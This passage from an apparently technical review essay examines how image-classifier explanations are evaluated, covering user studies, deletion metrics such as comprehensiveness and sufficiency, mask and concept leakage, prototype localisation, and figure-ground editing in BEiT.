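Müller and colleagues also gave the uncovered parts to the ResNet and checked whether the right category was among its five most likely answers out of 365. For lighthouses and windmills, the right category was among them for 80% of the drawn regions, 50% of XRAI's, 35% of the gaze regions and 30% of Grad-CAM's. People found the gaze regions about as useful as the drawn ones, but the network did much worse with the gaze regions, possibly because they consist of scattered blobs. For rooms, the network failed with all four kinds of region. We can't compare its accuracy directly with people's because they only had to accept or reject one label. But the results show that a region can be enough for a person and not for the network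 whose decision it is meant to explain.

This study tests whether people can recognise a scene from a region, not whether they can predict what the network will do. When the network gets the scene wrong, a region that makes the scene obvious might even mislead people about what the network will do.

### Tests of explanations built from groups

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 465 participants to predict a network's answers. The study included ACE, a method that cuts photographs into segments and clusters those that a network represents similarly. Participants saw images with explanations and the network's predictions, tried to work out the network's rule, and then predicted its output for new images. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent over three sessions, of participants who saw ACE's explanations and of a baseline group that didn't.

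| Categories | Baseline | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7 | 80.0 |

ACE's groups of segments hardly helped in the first case, and people did slightly worse with them in the other two. Geng and colleagues report significantly better results for their own method in the first two cases. Their method keeps a region only if blurring it switches off a feature that contributed to the label. People may therefore benefit more from regions chosen for their effect on the network than from regions grouped by resemblance. Neither method changes the network, so the study doesn't show how people would do with a network that computes its label from groups.

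BotCL comes closer to such a network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, built it with a version of slot attention in which each slot looks for one learned concept. For photographs they used 50 concepts. If a_m is the attention that a concept gives to region m, the concept's activation is

t = tanh(Σ a_m)

BotCL gives each concept an activation that is close to 0 if the concept is absent and close to 1 if it is clearly present. The label depends only on a weighted sum of these activations. BotCL uses the vector that summarises the region only in training, so the critics' question about what a group's vector contains doesn't arise when it classifies an image, but people still need to know what each concept responds to.

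BotCL classified 200 species of birds with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a similar network without concepts. Some of its concepts are easy to name, such as a bird's yellow head, but others are less natural, such as one for handwritten digits that apparently responds to a missing stroke. Wang and colleagues ran a user study with 20 participants for each concept. Such a study can support the weak claim only if it also includes an equally accurate network without slots.

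Medical images are a harder case because the user has to be an expert. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) use 12 slots in each of 12 layers, giving 144 concepts. They consider this too many for a doctor to weigh, so they combine the concepts into a few scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. On skin images, they report that the scales agree with structures dermatologists had marked. This suggests that the scales correspond to something dermatologists recognise, but it doesn't show that a dermatologist who sees them can predict the classifier's next diagnosis.

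*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), which introduced the method behind these networks, said that more work was needed on whether the slots' attention weights help explain predictions. The click task would suit a network like BotCL. Each of its concepts has the same meaning in every image, and the attention weights show directly where each concept responds, so researchers could score the clicks without a separate attribution method.

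## Whether grouped explanations show what decided the category

A person may correctly predict where a feature will respond without knowing whether it affected the label. Researchers usually check an explanation by removing the parts it identifies and seeing whether the label's probability falls.

### Removing regions or keeping only them

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the category's probability when researchers remove the highlighted regions. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those regions. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "leopard". If the probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted regions, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it falls to 0.80 with only those regions, sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the regions were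 nearly sufficient.

Either measure can mislead if used alone. If the head and the flank are each enough for the label, hiding the head may lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.85, although the network uses the head. If the label requires both, hiding the head may lower the probability to 0.20, which gives an explanation that cites only the head a high comprehensiveness of 0.70. Showing only the head may also give a probability of 0.20, and the resulting poor sufficiency of 0.70 shows that the explanation is incomplete.

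Because any cut-off for "highlighted" is arbitrary, Aasan and colleagues averaged both measures over the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the image. (Read literally, their formula would remove the top 99% first, but that would cause much larger falls than they report.) Suppose a network gives a category a probability of 0.90 from the whole image, and 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.85 when only those shares are kept. The average fall is 0.51. A sufficiency of about 0.5 therefore doesn't indicate a bad explanation, because hardly any network could recognise an animal from 1% of a picture.

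### The test of SPiT

Aasan and colleagues compared SPiT, which groups pixels into superpixels by colour, with two other transformers. One used square patches. The other used random tokens, which are irregular cells made by scattering points over the image and assigning each pixel to the nearest one, regardless of what the picture shows.

The team derived attributions from each network's tokens in two ways. The first, attention flow, multiplies the attention weights of all layers:

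A_flow = Π_i (0.1 I + 0.9 A_i)

Here A_i is the table of attention weights in layer i, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that bypasses attention. The second method finds the main direction in which the tokens vary, after adding some typical vectors for the predicted category. For comparison, the team ran LIME on about 64 separate superpixels per image, regardless of which tokens the network used. LIME blanks out random selections of these superpixels, records the resulting probabilities, and fits a linear equation to them.

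| Attribution | Measure | Square tokens | Random tokens | Superpixel tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Comprehensiveness | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.244 |
| Attention flow | Comprehensiveness | 0.160 | 0.223 | 0.259 |
| Main direction | Comprehensiveness | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.256 |
| LIME | Sufficiency | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.520 |
| Attention flow | Sufficiency | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.558 |
| Main direction | Sufficiency | 0.710 | 0.691 | 0.592 |

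In SPiT, attention flow beat LIME on comprehensiveness by 0.015, a small but statistically clear difference, while LIME did better on sufficiency. LIME had an advantage because it fits its equation to the effects of removing regions, which is close to what both measures test. Coming close to LIME is therefore a fairly good result for attention flow.

SPiT's gain could come from its tokens having irregular shapes or from their following the picture. Random tokens help separate these causes because they are irregular but don't follow the picture. With attention flow, comprehensiveness rises from 0.160 to 0.223 with random tokens and to 0.259 with superpixels, so most of the gain occurs without grouping. With the main direction, random tokens add only 0.003 and superpixels add another 0.047.

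However, these comparisons involve three different networks. If one network is more robust to missing regions than another, its probabilities will fall less even when both explanations are equally faithful. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) argues for a similar reason that tests which progressively delete an image cannot compare different models. A rough correction is to subtract each network's own LIME score. Random tokens then account for 72% of SPiT's gain in comprehensiveness with attention flow and 22% with the main direction. For sufficiency, the shares are 33% and 71%. Superpixels still do best in all four comparisons, but the control doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from grouping.

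### What a removed region leaves behind

A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the hole may have removed the evidence the network used, or the network may simply respond badly to holes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared ways of filling the hole and found that those which removed information most efficiently also made the images unfamiliar sooner. None avoided this trade-off. The reverse test, which starts with a blank image and restores regions, is similarly biased towards attributions that make the image look familiar again in the fewest steps, and these may not identify the regions that decided the label.

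The outline of a hole can also reveal the category. Suppose that half of the photographs show a cat on the left and half show a dog on the right, and that the attribution always covers the animal. After its removal, the side with the hole still identifies the animal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

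I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the category, M is the mask and x′ is the image after masking. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the hole is plainly visible, because the mask then adds nothing to what x′ already shows. In the example, the mask then contributes one bit, enough to tell cat from dog even if the remaining pixels show only lawn. The paper found that this leakage was significant for popular attribution methods on real data.

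Explanations built from groups are especially prone to this problem because good groups follow the outlines of objects. Removing a whole leopard leaves a leopard-shaped hole, and Athreya and Malladi found that many current models recognise at least three quarters of black silhouettes. If a model recognises the leopard from the hole's outline, comprehensiveness will be too low. Sufficiency may look too good, because the region kept has the same outline whether or not its interior matters.

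*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested the effect of mask outlines by covering the main object in ImageNet photographs, then cutting the same mask into four pieces and rearranging them. If a masking method hides the outline well, accuracy should be low with the intact mask and higher with the rearranged one, which leaves parts of the object visible. Of the methods compared, the paper's own, layer masking, had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one. With the other methods, the outline apparently helped the network identify the hidden object.

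One remedy is ROAD, the test introduced in the 2022 paper on evaluation strategy, which fills each hole with slightly noisy estimates of the missing pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* proposes deleting single patches, using masks that don't depend on the image and so can't carry information about its category. But a fixed patch may contain both leopard and branch, so deleting it can't test an explanation based on the leopard as a whole. Replacing a group's contents with something realistic would be a better test, like the sand that replaced the grass in the example of the two cow classifiers.

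Researchers still disagree about what a good score proves. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) reports that existing measures were poor at distinguishing advanced methods from random attributions. It proposes a measure that takes pairs of pixel groups and checks whether differences in their attribution scores match differences in their effects on the prediction. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD, but also treats overlap between an attribution and the outlined object as evidence of faithfulness. This assumes that the network relied on the object, so a faithful attribution for the cow classifier that relies on grass would score poorly on overlap.

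### Information that the explanation omits

An explanation can cite the right region and still omit part of what the classifier takes from it. In concept bottleneck models, this happens through information leakage. Suppose the concept "spotted coat" gets a score of 0.91 for leopards and 0.97 for cheetahs. The last layer can use the difference to tell the species apart, but the explanation reads "spotted coat" for both. In formal terms, leakage occurs when the predicted concept Ĉ contains more information about the label Y than the true concept C does:

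I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A concept embedding model (CEM) shows the user one score per concept but computes the label from a vector for each concept, so the label can depend on more information than the scores show. A slot poses the same risk, because its map may show only the leopard while its vector also contains information about the branch.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured leakage on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as beak shape. They trained a CEM and an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM), then used a linear classifier to try to predict the species from the concept scores alone. They did this with two kinds of concept labels. Labels per image record what an annotator saw in each photograph. With labels per species, every photograph of a species gets the same list of concepts, even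 if the bird's tail is out of view. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and concept labels | Model itself | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| CBM, per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM, per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM, per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

With per-image labels, 15.3 points of the CEM's accuracy could not be recovered from the scores it shows, though a more flexible classifier might recover some of them. A linear classifier given the CEM's full vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in those vectors. Rounding the scores to present or absent removed another 13.4 points, which had depended on small differences such as 0.91 versus 0.97.

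Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The CEM's concept score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blurred part often mattered to the label even when the explanation barely changed.

The concept scores can also contain information from the wrong place. In a separate experiment, the team trained models with labels per species and limited how much of the photograph could affect each local feature. With an ordinary ResNet50, a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% with windows of 33 by 33 pixels and to 16% with windows of 9 by 9. The best classifier that used the annotators' concept labels reached 37.5%. Those labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but it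 suggests that much of the accuracy above it came from something other than the named concepts.

Restricting the model in this way is one remedy, and it costs a lot of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the cost is unnecessary. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model limited to them will often be wrong. The proposed remedy is to keep the extra information but train the label predictor to use the concepts properly. During training, one sets all concepts to their true values and penalises the model if it still gets the label wrong:

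L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | C = c)), y)

Here g computes the concepts and any extra information from the image x, C = c replaces the concepts with their true values, f predicts the label, and L_y penalises predictions that differ from the true label y.

On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed activations was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species and found that 4.31 of the five matched on average, compared with 4.45 between two runs of the non-leaky model. Correcting concept scores by hand also made the leaky model more accurate, so the concepts do affect its labels.

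But the largest weights don't show how much the rest contribute. If five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.02, and all are fully active, the concepts add 5 to the score and the unnamed activations add 10. The extra 25.7 points of accuracy presumably come from information that the list of concepts leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. The second point seems wrong for a model whose label depends only on its concept scores, because those scores account for the prediction even when it is wrong. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

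*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect performance. The paper's test predicts the label from the concepts least correlated with it, once with the true concepts and once with the model's. If the model's concepts predict the label much better, they contain information they shouldn't. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the extra information directly, but the stability of the estimate depends on the classifier used.

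A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one such score as the average extra information about the task in the learned concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of this type for several models, each trained once, including 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. The ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, which means the concepts don't explain its decision.

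### Prototypes that match the wrong part

In prototype networks, a person may misjudge what makes a region match a prototype, as with the spotted catbird, and may also misjudge where the evidence for the match lies. ProtoPNet marks the position of the best match on the photograph, but a feature at that position can depend on much of the rest of the image.

The model with small windows in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues avoids this uncertainty about location and otherwise works much like a prototype network. It compares a learned vector p_i for each concept with the feature vector z_i at every position (u, v) and keeps the best match:

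s_i = max over (u, v) of cos(z_i(u, v), p_i)

Each feature depends only on its own window of 33 by 33 pixels, so the position of a match shows which part of the image the evidence came from. When concepts were labelled per species, the best match was close to the correct part for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts. The model used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. Such a model might match "striped tail" to the beak.

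This happened because the head is the best clue to the species, and every photograph of a species had the same concept labels. Training with separate labels for each image reduced the difference to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. Matches for tails and legs were still in the right place less than 10% of the time.

Saralajew and colleagues describe several recent remedies for this mismatch. Some methods add a training penalty to keep features aligned with positions in the image, and another uses CLIP to guide prototypes towards the right region. A third computes prototypes on segmented parts, which is closest to the grouping proposal. Saralajew and colleagues object that these methods encourage correct locations but don't guarantee them. Even perfect segments wouldn't solve the problem of labels, since a prototype for the tail could still learn to match the segment that contains the head.

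### Editing figure and ground

Deletion tests and leakage measures don't show how a network forms groups. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for the components that do this in BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches. They made 10,000 black-and-white images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch, and hid the patches covering the notch. BEiT could fill these patches with black, which turns the dart into a convex triangle, or with white, which keeps the notch. People tend to see convex regions as figures, and BEiT usually completed the triangle.

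BEiT doesn't predict pixels directly but chooses from a fixed set of visual codes. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each attention head favoured codes for black over codes for white:

vote = (oᵀW)_figure − (oᵀW)_ground

Here o is the head's output, and W converts it into scores for the codes. A head that adds 0.5 to the black codes and 0.2 to the white ones has a vote of 0.3 for the triangle. The running total stayed near zero through most of the network and moved clearly towards the triangle only in the last layer. But L0H9, a head in the first layer, already favoured the triangle weakly and consistently. A later head, L9H6, favoured the notch.

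When the researchers then multiplied the output of L0H9 by 0.3 and left the other heads unscaled, BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle to the notch. Changing the completion by changing a component is stronger evidence than a correlation between activity and grouping. However, the researchers had tried several heads and scaling factors from −2 to 2, so the result needs confirming on other images and networks. L0H9 may also have other functions that the scaling disturbs. Filling a notch with black also isn't quite the same as assigning an edge to one side, which is what separates figure from ground.

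The experiment partly answers the objection that a Gestalt principle is a regularity, not a mechanism. It identifies components inside the network, shows that one of them affects the completion, and gives some idea of their order. It doesn't show what L0H9 detects in the image or how later layers turn its weak contribution into a triangle. Researchers studying curve detectors in InceptionV1 went further by tracing the connections and building a working copy by hand.

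The result also concerns a completed shape, so it can't show that figure and ground decide a category. To test that, researchers could train BEiT to classify and then scale the same head on pictures whose label depends on which side of an edge is the figure, as in Rubin's drawing of a vase and two profiles. If scaling that head changed the label from "vase" to "face" but left the labels of ordinary photographs unchanged, and scaling other heads didn't change "vase" to "face", the network's grouping would have helped decide the category. Researchers would still have to change the figure's outline and texture separately to find out which the network then relied on.
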